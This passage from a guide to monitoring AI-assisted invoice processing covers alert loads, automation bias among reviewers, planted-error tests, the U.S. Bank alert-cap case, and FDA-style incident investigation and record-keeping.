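| First | 600 | 27 (4.5%) | 1.2% |
| Second | 600 | 33 (5.5%) | 1.4% |
| Third | 600 | 39 (6.5%) | 1.6% |
| Fourth | 600 | 45 (7.5%) | 1.8% |

The overall error rate rises by only about 0.2 percentage points with each change and never reaches 2%. But every group of added invoices has an error rate above 3.8%, so each change loses money. After the fourth change, the company saves $9,600 a month on reviews and loses about $15,100 through errors that reviewers would have caught. The saving is visible immediately, but the losses emerge slowly and may show up in another department's budget. To avoid these losses, the approvers should check the error rate of the added invoices separately and compare each proposed cut-off with both the current one and the original.

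A long queue at month-end increases the pressure to lower the posting threshold. In another of Emett and colleagues' examples, a wrong currency conversion setting caused a reconciliation system to flag many matches as exceptions, which delayed the close by two days. Lowering the threshold might have cleared the queue, but it would have left the faulty setting in place. The team instead added an automatic check of the currency rates every morning.

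Suppression rules, which stop certain cases from producing an alert or going to review, can have the same effect as a lower threshold. Staff often have a good reason for adding them. For example, they may exempt a supplier from review because its unusual date format causes false alarms every week. A year later, the supplier may have changed its invoices and staff may have forgotten the exemption. For AI systems that search for anomalies, Emett and colleagues recommend giving suppression rules an expiry date, so that someone has to justify keeping them.

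A U.S. Bank rule blocked new alerts on any account that had produced one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. According to FinCEN, a limited review of three detection rules in 2013 found that the block had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been worth investigating. An expiry date on the blocking rule would have helped only if someone had examined a sample of the suppressed alerts before renewing the rule.

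## How many alerts people can handle, and how well they review them

The cost rule assumed that reviewers have time for every invoice it selects and catch 70% of the errors in the invoices they review. Both assumptions may fail when the queue is long, because a reviewer who falls behind has less time for each invoice.

### The alert load

Suppose 400 of the company's 20,000 monthly invoices are wrong, and a rule selects invoices for review. It catches 360 of the wrong ones (90%), misses the other 40, and wrongly flags 980 of the 19,600 correct ones (5%). The reviewers receive 1,340 alerts, of which 27% are real. At six minutes each, that is 134 hours of work a month, almost a full-time job.

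Most of the alerts are false because there are 49 correct invoices for every wrong one, so flagging even a small share of the correct ones produces many false alerts. The share of alerts that are real falls as errors become rarer.

| Error rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Hours a month | Review time per real alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 720 | 960 | 43% | 168 | 14 minutes |
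| 2% | 360 | 980 | 27% | 134 | 22 minutes |
| 1% | 180 | 990 | 15% | 117 | 39 minutes |
| 0.5% | 90 | 995 | 8% | 109 | 72 minutes |
| 0.1% | 18 | 999 | 1.8% | 102 | 5.7 hours |

Improving the extraction model so that its error rate falls from 2% to 0.1% therefore reduces the review workload by only about a quarter. Reducing false flags saves much more time. If the error rate stays at 2% but the rule wrongly flags 2% of correct invoices instead of 5%, reviewers get 752 alerts, almost half of them real errors, and 75 hours of work.

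The time per alert matters just as much. In the invoice pipeline described at the start, reviewers needed about 45 seconds per flagged document. At that speed, 1,340 alerts would take about 17 hours. Forty-five seconds may be enough to compare an amount with the scanned page, but an alert that requires a message to the supplier can take much longer than six minutes. The company should time a sample of its own alerts, including difficult ones.

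Monthly totals also hide peaks. A reviewer who works on alerts for seven hours a day can handle 70 a day, or 1,470 in a month with 21 working days. Even if that is enough for the month's total, she will have 192 alerts left over when the books close if 30% arrive in the last three days. She will then need about 11 working days of the next month to catch up. Any false alarms from the statistical measures add to this work.

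### What hospitals have learned about alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means that people who receive too many irrelevant alerts stop giving the relevant ones enough attention. Much of the research concerns hospital software that warns doctors about allergies, doses or dangerous drug combinations as they write a prescription. Doctors can usually dismiss the warning and prescribe the drug anyway, which is known in hospital studies as an override. In the invoice queue, an override means that the reviewer rejects the AI's output, so the equivalent of a dismissed warning is a flagged invoice that the reviewer accepts unchanged.

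Doctors dismiss most alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a review of 44 studies that has not yet been peer reviewed, estimates that doctors dismiss 79.8% of alerts about drug combinations. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the rate for all kinds of alert ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals dismissed 95% of 4.4 million alerts. For inpatients, the hospitals generated 323 alerts per 100 medications ordered.

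A high dismissal rate can be correct if most alerts are false, so judging the rate requires knowing how many alerts were real. In the invoice example, 73% of the alerts are false, so a perfect reviewer would dismiss 73%. A reviewer who dismissed 80% would wrongly dismiss at least 92 of the 360 real alerts, and one who dismissed 95% would wrongly dismiss at least 293.

The hospital studies therefore also asked experts whether each dismissal was justified. In Poly and colleagues' review, the share of dismissals judged justified ranged from 29.4% to 100%. It was at least 63.4% for allergy warnings, but ranged from 0% to 95% for warnings about drug combinations. Some of this variation may be because each research team developed its own criteria. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and all five reported more harm after unjustified dismissals.

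Even unjustified dismissals do not prove alert fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, using the number of alerts as a stand-in. Three reported whether dismissals were justified.

Ray and colleagues argue that tired or overloaded doctors would dismiss every kind of alert at a similarly high rate, but in one study they discuss, the rates differed considerably by type. Alerts about drug combinations had the most unjustified dismissals, though not the most dismissals overall. The doctors may have underestimated the danger, or it may have been poorly explained in the alerts, and sending fewer alerts would not solve either problem.

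Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a substantial and lasting fall in appropriate responses from a baseline, after allowing for other causes. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated this measure, but an invoice company could easily try it. The company would record what share of real alerts reviewers act on in the first months, then watch whether that share declines as alerts accumulate.

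The hospital percentages are a poor forecast for an invoice queue. A prescribing alert interrupts a doctor during another task, and she often has information about the patient that the software lacks. An invoice reviewer has the queue as her main job and the original document on her screen. The hospital evidence is more relevant to a department manager who approves payments between meetings.

### What an override rate can reveal

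In the invoice queue, the share of AI outputs that reviewers override depends on the share of flagged invoices that are wrong and the share of those errors that reviewers catch. The company usually knows neither. If reviewers never change a correct invoice, the override rate is the product of these two shares, so the same rate can result from few errors that are mostly caught or many that are mostly missed.

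| Flagged invoices that are wrong | Errors the reviewers catch | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | 100% | 19% |
| 27% | 70% | 19% |
| 63% | 30% | 19% |

In the last row, both the AI system and the reviewers perform badly, yet the dashboard looks the same as it does with perfect reviewers. Likewise, a drop from 19% to 8% could mean that the share of wrong invoices in the queue has fallen from 27% to 11%, or that the reviewers now catch 30% of errors instead of 70%.

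A second person can resolve this by re-checking a random sample of the invoices that reviewers accepted. Suppose reviewers override 252 of the 1,340 invoices and accept 1,088. If the second check suggests that about 10% of the accepted ones are wrong, reviewers missed roughly 108 errors and caught 252 of about 360, or 70%.

The reasons people give for their decisions are less helpful. In O'Sullivan and colleagues' review, the most common ones, such as "Will monitor", provided little insight into fatigue. At the Saudi hospitals, staff recorded no reason for 37.7% of the alerts. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* adds that a dismissed alert may have been badly timed, or it may have been a duplicate or a known exception. It recommends also monitoring response times, how many alerts each role receives, and what happens afterwards.

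### Accepting wrong advice from a machine

A reviewer with plenty of time may still miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of resulting mistake. People may follow wrong advice, such as by accepting a wrong amount that the system filled in, or miss a problem that the system did not point out, such as a wrong tax code on an invoice flagged only for its date.

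Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures taken from tables in company reports, a task that closely resembles invoice review. Each participant saw ten figures presented as AI suggestions, some of them wrong. The researchers randomly varied whether people had to enter the correct value when they rejected a suggestion, whether the first three suggestions were right, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

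People who had to enter corrections accepted more of the wrong suggestions. The researchers assigned this requirement at random, so it probably caused the difference. The bonus had no consistent effect. Participants who were skeptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who liked automation, and attitudes predicted performance better than demographic factors. The researchers could not assign attitudes, so the skeptics may also have been more careful in general.

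The participants were paid online workers with no stake in the figures, which may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. So did three of the nine that found it, but their evidence of bias was much weaker.

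*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also found a large difference between groups. It measured how often people in an identification exercise gave up their own answer to follow wrong AI advice. The rate was 9.0% for a sample of the general public and 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy. In some versions of the exercise, participants had no way to work out the right answer, whereas an invoice reviewer can usually find it on the invoice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that the bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

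However, even experts do not always review carefully. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted. They overlooked missing information about as often as wrong information. This does not prove automation bias, since physicians might miss just as many errors in a colleague's draft. But a company that relies on review has to deal with the missed errors whatever their cause.

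The table shows how different catch rates would affect the 400 wrong invoices, 40 of which never reach a reviewer. It also gives the error cut-off from the cost rule, assuming a review costs $4 and an error costs $150 on average.

| Errors the reviewers catch | Wrong invoices corrected | Wrong invoices left | Review worthwhile above an error chance of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 324 | 76 | 3.0% |
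| 70% | 252 | 148 | 3.8% |
| 30% | 108 | 292 | 8.9% |

If its reviewers were as unreliable as the physicians in that study, the company would spend 134 hours a month on review and still book almost three quarters of its incorrect invoices.

### Why people miss rare errors

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even without advice from a machine. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people searching for targets in images missed a larger share of them when targets were rarer. In one experiment with targets in 10% of the images, individuals missed more than half of the targets.

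Combining several people's judgments usually helped, but not in that condition, because a majority vote makes detection worse when each person misses more than half of the errors. If three people each miss 30% of errors independently, a majority vote misses 22%, but if each misses 55%, it misses 57%. In the second case, it would be better to act whenever any one of the three sees an error. They would then miss only about 17%, but there would be more false alarms.

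This effect should be stronger in the weekly sample, where only 2% of the invoices are wrong, than in the review queue, where 27% are. That is a serious problem for the company because the weekly sample is its best measure of the error rate. If reviewers miss half of the errors in the sample and find eight in 400 invoices, there were actually about 16, and the error rate is about 4% instead of 2%.

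The company can estimate how many errors its checkers miss by having two people independently check the same invoices. Suppose each person checks the same 1,600 invoices and finds 24 errors, and 16 of those errors are found by both. Each person has found 16 of the other's 24, or two thirds. If each also catches two thirds of all errors, the sample contains about 24 ÷ ⅔ = 36. That is an error rate of about 2.25%, compared with the 1.5% that either person would have reported alone. The true rate may be higher, since some errors are so hard to see that both people miss them.

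As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, so the people who check it may catch a smaller share of them. A catch rate measured in the first month may therefore be too high an estimate a year later, even if nobody has become careless.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to give reviewers material with known errors and count how many they find. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used this method on an AI checker for scientific papers. The checker found 60% of the 90 mistakes that the researchers inserted. It found about two thirds of those in formulas but only 54% of those in cross-references. Human researchers also confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes that the checker reported (83.2%), but this figure does not measure how many it missed.

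An invoice company could plant 20 errors a month in each reviewer's queue, adding about two hours of review time. If a reviewer catches 14 of the 20, her catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 85%. If she catches 70 out of 100, the interval narrows to 60% to 78%. One month's result is therefore too uncertain to judge an individual, but a team's combined results soon become useful.

The planted errors should resemble real ones. The best source is old invoices that the system misread, with dates and reference numbers changed to fit the current month. Obvious mistakes, such as an amount of zero, would make the reviewers seem more accurate than they are. The company should also plant different kinds of error, because a reviewer may catch every wrong amount but miss most wrong tax codes.

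Too many planted errors would distort the result. Adding 20 to a queue of 1,340 barely changes the share of wrong invoices, but adding 20 to a weekly sample of 400 would raise the number of errors from eight to 28. People would probably then find a larger share of them than they normally do. Planting one or two errors a week over several months would be better for the weekly sample.

The software must recognize every planted invoice, block its payment if the reviewer accepts it, and exclude it from the error and override rates. Reviewers should know that the company plants errors but not which invoices contain them. If everyone on the team misses the same kind of error, the cause is more likely to be the screen or the instructions than carelessness.

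### Remedies and the evidence for them

A company with a long queue of alerts can rank them by multiplying the estimated chance of an error by the amount at stake. An invoice with a 5% chance of a $10,000 error ($500) then comes before one with a 60% chance of a $200 error ($120). Staff still need to check a random sample from the bottom of the list to find out whether the ranking is right.

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. Of the prescriptions that triggered mandatory alerts, 96.9% were intercepted, compared with 54.2% for warnings and 0.99% for reminders. Reminders made up 42% of all alerts but led to little more than 1% of the interceptions. The levels were not assigned at random, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the label from the seriousness of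 the problem. Still, a category of alert that almost nobody acts on is a good candidate for removal from the queue.

In a randomized trial with 9,887 patients, nine Dutch intensive care units began showing doctors only the alerts for high-risk drug combinations, and patients then received 12% fewer of those combinations. Four of the units had not used such alerts before, so the improvement came partly from introducing useful alerts, not only from removing useless ones. Much of the other research on prescribing alerts is weaker. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that most of the studies it reviewed fell short of its quality criteria. Only about a fifth of the before-and-after studies accounted for seasonal changes, which would also distort a comparison between a company's invoice queue in a quiet August and its queue at year-end.

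Grouping alerts helps when many have the same cause. If a supplier that sends 300 invoices a month changes its layout, 300 separate alerts could take 30 hours to review. A single alert that lists all 300 lets one reviewer find the cause and then correct the invoices together. The reviewer should first open several of them, in case the group contains a different error.

*Trusting the Tool* reports research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. For an invoice, the software could highlight where on the page it found the amount, which a reviewer can verify in seconds. A paragraph about why the amount is plausible gives her more to read and nothing to compare with the document.

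A reviewer can also make her own decision before she sees the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance on the AI. The method takes longer because the reviewer does more of the work herself. Manual processing took 75 extra seconds per document in the invoice pipeline, and at that rate 1,340 alerts would need about 28 more hours a month. The company could limit the method to large payments, or ask the reviewer to type in only the amount and let software compare it with the AI's.

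This method also produces a good measure of automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, describes counting the cases in which wrong advice overturned a person's correct first judgment. This count excludes errors the reviewer would have made anyway. The paper also notes that evidence on time pressure is mixed, so a company should not assume that slower reviews are always better.

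Beck and colleagues' finding about corrections suggests an easier remedy. Many systems let a reviewer accept an invoice with one click but require a new value, a reason and perhaps a manager's approval to reject it. Each of those steps has a purpose, but together they encourage reviewers to accept. The company can shorten the correction form and add a small step before acceptance, such as confirming the total from the document.

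Training should include some of the system's mistakes from the beginning. Beck and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. New reviewers who spend their first week on easy invoices may come to believe that the system is always right.

Another common suggestion is to rotate reviewers between tasks. A company can test this by planting errors and comparing the share reviewers catch in the first and second halves of a shift. If they catch 75 of 100 in the first half and 60 of 100 in the second, the drop is probably not due to chance alone, and shorter shifts on the queue are worth trying. With 20 planted errors per reviewer a month, a team of five would need two months.

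A reviewer's mistake can also be harder to correct than an error the AI fails to flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments in SNAP, the US food assistance program, assuming that the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and people correct 80% of those flagged. Unflagged cases could still go through ordinary review later, but flagged cases could not, so failed corrections affected the results slightly more than missed flags did. When corrections were less reliable, 24 jurisdictions met the target, compared with 25 when flags were less reliable. The invoice company has some protection against reviewers' mistakes because its weekly sample includes invoices that a reviewer has already accepted.

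### U.S. Bank and the limits of its staff

If the queue is still too long after all this, a company may be tempted to cut alerts to the number its existing staff can handle. U.S. Bank did this for years with its money-laundering alerts. As described earlier, it capped the output of its busiest detection rules and stopped the tests that showed what it was missing.

The bank's managers knew that the workload was growing. According to FinCEN, the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering program warned the chief compliance officer in December 2009 that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". He projected that alerts would rise by 47% and that inquiries from law enforcement would more than double. In 2012, the bank had over $340 billion in assets and only 30 investigators. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found that the system had raised alerts on more than 57,000 customers, possibly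 including duplicates, and that the bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them for suspicious activity.

The tests below the alert limits had shown that the caps caused the bank to miss suspicious transactions. Prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said that the share of tested transactions the bank should have reported was regularly above 25%, and in some tests as high as 80%. In about 2014, an outside consultant examined 68 accounts that had fallen below the limits in 2013 and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them. Of the 2,121 reports that the bank eventually filed late, 1,528 resulted from suppressed alerts. They covered more than $310 million in suspicious transactions.

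Prosecutors found that bank officials also deliberately concealed the caps from the OCC, the bank's main regulator. In 2013, the chief compliance officer removed references to the caps from a presentation that employees had prepared for the chief executive.

The penalties announced in February 2018 totaled $613 million. The four announced amounts add up to $803 million because they overlap. The parent company's $528 million settlement with prosecutors included the $75 million penalty that the OCC (2018) imposed on the bank. FinCEN set its penalty at $185 million but required only $70 million in additional payment. The Federal Reserve Board (2018) fined the parent company another $15 million.

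FinCEN noted that it had already told the industry it considered alert caps based on staff numbers reckless. A bank or any other company can still reasonably raise a threshold if evidence shows that the lost alerts have little value. U.S. Bank had evidence that the alerts it was losing were valuable, but it kept the caps so that it could employ fewer people.

The invoice company can apply the same distinction. Suppose its staff can review only 1,000 of the 1,340 alerts. Before dropping the 340 lowest-ranked alerts, the company brings in temporary staff to check them all for a month. If they contain three errors, reviewing them costs $1,360 and prevents about $315 in losses, so the company can drop them even if it has enough staff to review them. If they contain 50 errors, review prevents about $5,250 in losses, and the company needs more reviewers, fewer false flags or a slower expansion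 of automatic processing.

Until the company has solved the shortage, it should keep unreviewed alerts open in the queue and hold the payments concerned where it can. Management and the risk function can then see how many alerts are waiting and for how long, which they couldn't do if a cap removed those alerts.

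## Investigating an alert and recording the response

A reviewer can usually resolve an alert about a single invoice by looking at the document. An alert about the whole process takes longer because someone has to find out why the measure changed. The system keeps posting invoices during that time.

Companies have no agreed procedure yet for investigating alerts from AI-driven processes. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods. Drug makers do have a procedure, because US regulations require them to investigate every laboratory result that falls outside a product's specification. Much of the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on these investigations, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), applies equally well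 to invoice processing.

In an invented example, the invoice company's sample of 400 invoices for the week of March 2 contains 19 wrong invoices, above the warning level of 17 but below the stop level of 24. If the true error rate were still 2%, a sample would contain 19 or more wrong invoices only about once in 1,800 weeks. The head of accounts payable receives the alert at 9:10 on Monday, March 9.

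### The steps and who may take them

Emett and colleagues want companies to set escalation paths in advance and define who must hear about an incident and how quickly. The table shows how the invoice company might do this, using example time limits.

| Step | Who may take it | When to escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the alert | Control owner or a named deputy | Nobody responds within two working hours |
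| Check the alert's own data | Someone who did not check the original sample | The data are unreliable and no other measure covers the risk |
| Contain the harm | Anyone on duty may hold payments; the owner may send more invoices to review or order a rollback | The count reaches the stop level, or wrong payments have already gone out |
| Find the cause | Owner, with IT and the vendor | No cause after five working days |
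| Look back for affected cases | Owner's staff | Errors reach a closed accounting period or affect customers |
| Correct them | Accountants with authority to post corrections | The total exceeds a set amount |
| Decide whether to change the baseline or threshold | Owner proposes, risk function approves | The two disagree |
| Close with a reason | Owner, plus a second person for serious alerts | The same cause has come back |

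Acknowledging an alert means only that a named person has taken charge of it. The next steps are normally to check the data and then hold the suspect payments, but if the check would take more than an hour or so, the company should hold the payments first.

### Checking the measurement

The FDA wants an investigation to start by checking the measurement, without assuming a cause. The laboratory supervisor discusses the method with the analyst, examines the raw data, verifies the calculations and confirms that the instruments work, if possible before anyone discards the tested material. At the invoice company, staff would save the 400 sampled invoices and the system's outputs, then check that the sample came from both paths, that nobody counted an invoice twice and that the 19 errors really are errors. In the example, a second checker confirms all 19.

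Drawing new samples until one looks normal can hide a real problem. FDA's 2006 version of the same guidance describes firms that repeated a test until it passed and then disregarded the failures, which the agency calls "testing into compliance". If the true invoice error rate is 4%, a sample of 400 stays below the warning level 57% of the time, so at least one of two further samples would look normal about four times in five.

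The FDA therefore expects firms to set the maximum number of retests in advance and to report every result. A firm may throw out a result only if it has documented an event that can reasonably explain it. For the weekly sample, that event might be someone drawing all 400 invoices from the review queue. If staff often find faults like this, the sampling procedure needs to be fixed.

### Containing the harm

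The company should choose the narrowest measure that covers all the suspect cases. It can hold one supplier's payments, send one type of document to the review queue, raise the confidence cut-off for all invoices, return to an earlier model or OCR version, or stop automatic posting altogether. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026), a paper on security incidents, adds the options of disabling a vulnerable connection to other software and filtering the model's inputs and outputs.

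In the example, 11 of the 19 wrong invoices come from one packaging supplier that sends about 600 a month. At 9:40 the head of accounts payable holds payments to the supplier and sends its new invoices to review, which adds about 140 a week to the queue. All other suppliers' invoices continue as before.

Emett and colleagues recommend explicit rollback triggers and a playbook that matches common AI failures with corrective actions agreed in advance. The playbook is most useful at month-end, when stopping automatic posting is especially inconvenient and people are most likely to argue about it. Before relying on a rollback, staff should run the fixed set of old invoices through the restored version, because it may have its own faults.

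### Telling the causes apart

Emett and colleagues list causes to consider, including configuration errors, prompt design, poor data, unapproved model changes, vendor changes and problems with retrieval, the step where the system looks up reference material, such as a supplier list, before it answers. Several of these causes can produce the same rise in errors, so the investigator needs a test for each.

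| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Input change | Run older and newer documents through the same version | Only the newer ones come out wrong |
| Model or vendor change | Re-run old documents with the company's settings unchanged | Their results differ from before |
| Prompt or retrieval change | Restore the earlier prompt or reference data and keep the model the same | The errors disappear |
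| Process change | Compare the outputs with the rules that applied before the change | They are right under the old rules |
| Chance | Check one fresh random sample, of a size set in advance | The rate is near the baseline and the errors have nothing in common |

The head of accounts payable checks the change log first because it takes only minutes, and finds no recent changes. She then re-runs the fixed set of 200 old invoices and gets the same results as before, so the software probably still works as it did. She then compares the supplier's invoices from before and after February 25. The system booked those in the old layout correctly. The new template prints a volume rebate below the total, and the system books the amount before the rebate. The arithmetic checks pass because the subtotal and tax add up to that amount.

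The other eight errors come from different suppliers and have no common feature. Without the packaging supplier's 12 invoices, the sample has eight errors in 388, or 2.1%, which is normal.

Input changes also include missing data. In one of Emett and colleagues' examples, a carrier changed its data format and fuel surcharges dropped out of the cost reports. The team added a nightly comparison of received and expected fields. In an example of a retrieval fault, a marketing team's AI summaries left out a competitor's new product because one data source had stopped updating. The prompt and model had not changed, so the investigator would have had to check when the source was last updated.

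An alert can have several overlapping causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains why Claude Code, the company's programming tool, got worse for some users in March and April 2026. On March 4, Anthropic reduced the tool's default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. On April 16, it added a prompt instruction to keep answers short. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline.

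At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems. It found the harm from the prompt instruction by removing lines from the prompt and measuring the effect of each with a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. An invoice company can also change one thing at a time to find a fault. It should add documents like the failed ones to its fixed set, because a set that lacks them can give normal results during a real fault.

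An unchanged version number does not rule out a vendor fault. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes an Anthropic notice about a faulty update to the software that runs its models. The update reduced the quality of some Claude Opus 4.1 responses for 56.5 hours in August 2025, from a Monday evening to early Thursday (UTC). A company that ran its fixed set every Monday morning would have missed it.

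For faults like this, the company needs records from the time. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, recommends tracking the model version, the input and the output. Staff can then rerun the stored inputs and compare the results. They should run each input several times, because a language model's answers can differ between runs even when nothing is wrong.

Chance is the hardest explanation to establish, because a normal second sample does not prove it. Nine errors in a fresh sample of 400 would make a true rate of 4% unlikely, but a true rate of 3% would still produce nine or fewer errors about a quarter of the time.

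### Looking back for affected cases

Once staff know the cause, they have to search for every case it affected, including those from before the alert. The FDA similarly requires drug makers to keep investigating after they reject a failed batch, because other batches may have the same fault.

The search should start from the first case the cause could have affected. In the example, that is February 25, when the new template first arrived. The previous week's sample had 13 errors, five of them from this supplier, but 13 was below the warning level. Staff find 236 invoices in the new layout. Reviewers had corrected 24 of them, and the other 212 are wrong in the books. The company has already paid 41 of those 212, overpaying by $1,560 in total.

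This search is easy because staff can select invoices by supplier and date. If the cause were an intermittent vendor fault, they would have to sample invoices at random from each day or week to find out when errors rose, then re-check every invoice from the affected period, or at least the largest ones.

### COSO's contract-clause case

The legal team whose contract-clause tool became less accurate after a vendor's OCR update is the clearest example of why looking back is important. The tool had trouble with scanned faxes, so the team had already added software to identify the document type, sent low-confidence faxes to people, and required reviewers to confirm each extraction before anyone based a legal decision on it. When quarterly monitoring revealed the effect of the update, the team rolled it back within 24 hours.

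A rollback protects contracts that arrive afterwards but does not correct those the tool has processed since the update. Emett and colleagues give no date for the update and mention no search for affected contracts. The reviewers' confirmations would have limited the harm, but a reviewer who is confirming the clauses on the screen can easily overlook one that the tool failed to extract.

To complete the response, the team would get the date of the update from the vendor, list every contract processed since then and run them all through the restored version. Lawyers would then have to read only the contracts on which the two versions disagreed, plus a random sample of the rest. The 24-hour rollback is a good result for containment, but it doesn't show how long the fault lasted.

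### Correcting the cases and deciding what to change

In the invoice example, accountants correct 171 invoices before payment and ask the supplier to credit the $1,560. IT adds an extraction rule for the new template on March 12. The supplier's invoices stay in the review queue until 78 in a row are right, which is enough to show that the error rate is below the 3.8% cut-off for review.

The baseline and the 17-error threshold stay the same because the alert was correct, but the company excludes the two affected weeks from any future baseline. It considers adding an alert for changed layouts from regular suppliers, which would have detected the problem on February 25 instead of March 9. The risk function has to approve the new alert, as it would any other change to a threshold.

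### The record

The FDA expects the written review to include the reason for the investigation, the parts of the process that may have caused the problem, the actual or probable cause, whether the problem has happened before, and the corrective actions. A record of an AI-driven process also needs the software versions and the affected cases. This is the invented company's record of the alert:

| Field | Entry |
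|---|---|
| Measure, value, threshold | Wrong invoices in weekly sample, March 2–6: 19 of 400; warning level 17 |
| Versions | Model, prompt and OCR versions listed; no change since baseline |
| Times | First affected invoice February 25; alert March 9, 9:10; first action March 9, 9:40; closure March 23 |
| Person | Head of accounts payable, by name |
| Evidence examined | The 19 invoices and outputs; change log; re-run of 200 old invoices; supplier's invoices before and after February 25 |
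| Finding | System books the amount before the rebate on the supplier's new template; 11 of the 19 errors; other eight unrelated |
| Earlier occurrences | None with this supplier; one similar case last October |
| Action | Payments on hold and invoices to review from March 9; new extraction rule March 12 |
| Affected cases | 236 invoices, 212 wrong: 171 corrected before payment, 41 overpaid by $1,560, credit received March 18; list attached |
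| Baseline and threshold | No change; two weeks excluded from future baselines; layout alert proposed |
| Approval | Risk function approved return to automatic posting, March 17 |
| Follow-up test | 78 invoices in a row without error; sample for March 16–20 had seven errors, none from this supplier |
| Reason for closing | Cause reproduced, affected invoices corrected, errors stopped |

Another person could use the attached list and the stored documents to repeat the investigation and decide whether she agrees.

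Suppose the record for the same alert were only "March 9: reviewed, OK". The head of accounts payable could have written this after doing all the work described above, or after dismissing the alert without investigating it. A sign-off alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone investigated. It also doesn't help the staff who have to recover the 41 overpayments, or who see the same fault at another supplier in June.

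Emett and colleagues also recommend a remediation log, which lists each issue with its root cause, the corrective action and the results of follow-up testing. Keeping this log separate from the alert records makes sense because one fault can cause several alerts, and a permanent repair can take months. Each entry should have an owner, a due date and links to the related alerts. For serious deficiencies, Emett and colleagues want the company's governance bodies to receive the action plan and its timeline.

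### When the right response is to do nothing

When an investigation finds no fault, the record should explain why no action was necessary. For an alert at exactly 17 errors, the owner could write: "A second checker confirmed all 17 errors. The software has not changed, and neither have the results on the fixed set of old invoices. The errors came from 16 suppliers and had no common type. The one additional sample our procedure allows had seven errors in 400. The high count was probably due to chance, so I am taking no action. I will reopen the investigation if either of the next two samples has 13 or more errors." This note takes a few minutes to write and commits the owner to a specific condition for reopening the investigation.

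An investigation can also end without a clear answer. The FDA gives the example of a drug that must contain 90% to 110% of the stated amount. One test gives 89.5%, seven retests give between 98.8% and 99.1%, and a full investigation finds no fault in the laboratory or the factory. The firm may conclude that the first result did not reflect the batch's true quality and release the batch, but it has to keep that result and give it full consideration. An invoice company that finds no cause for an alert should likewise record "no cause found" instead of choosing the most convenient cause.

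How much detail a record needs depends on the case. FinCEN (2025) and four other US agencies told banks that they do not have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. If a bank chooses to document it, a short statement is usually enough, with more detail for complex investigations. A law firm writing on Mondaq still considers such documentation prudent (*New FinCEN FAQs Clarify Certain SAR Filing Requirements*). The agencies' guidance covers only suspicious activity reports. A company that wants to show that its alerts led to a decision needs at least a short statement.

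The company should also count how often it attributes an alert to chance. At a true error rate of 2%, the weekly sample reaches 17 errors about once every 300 weeks. Three such explanations in a year would suggest that the baseline is wrong or that nobody is looking hard for causes.

### Outliers that a person noticed

Sometimes a clerk notices a problem that triggered no alert, such as a $48,000 invoice from a supplier that normally bills about $4,800. Staff should record the problem in the same system as the alerts, with the clerk's name, the time, the document and what looked wrong. The investigation follows the same steps, but the owner also records why there was no alert. The company may have had no measure for that kind of error, the threshold may have been too wide, or a single case may have been too small to change a total noticeably. The owner can then decide whether a new alert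 would be worth the false alarms.

Such reports deserve attention even if the dashboard looks normal. Anthropic said it was able to find and fix its three faults because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. But an unusual case may still be correct. The $48,000 invoice could be for a large order, so someone has to compare it with the order. The FDA likewise notes that statistical outlier tests can show that a result is extreme but not what caused it.

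### Measuring the response

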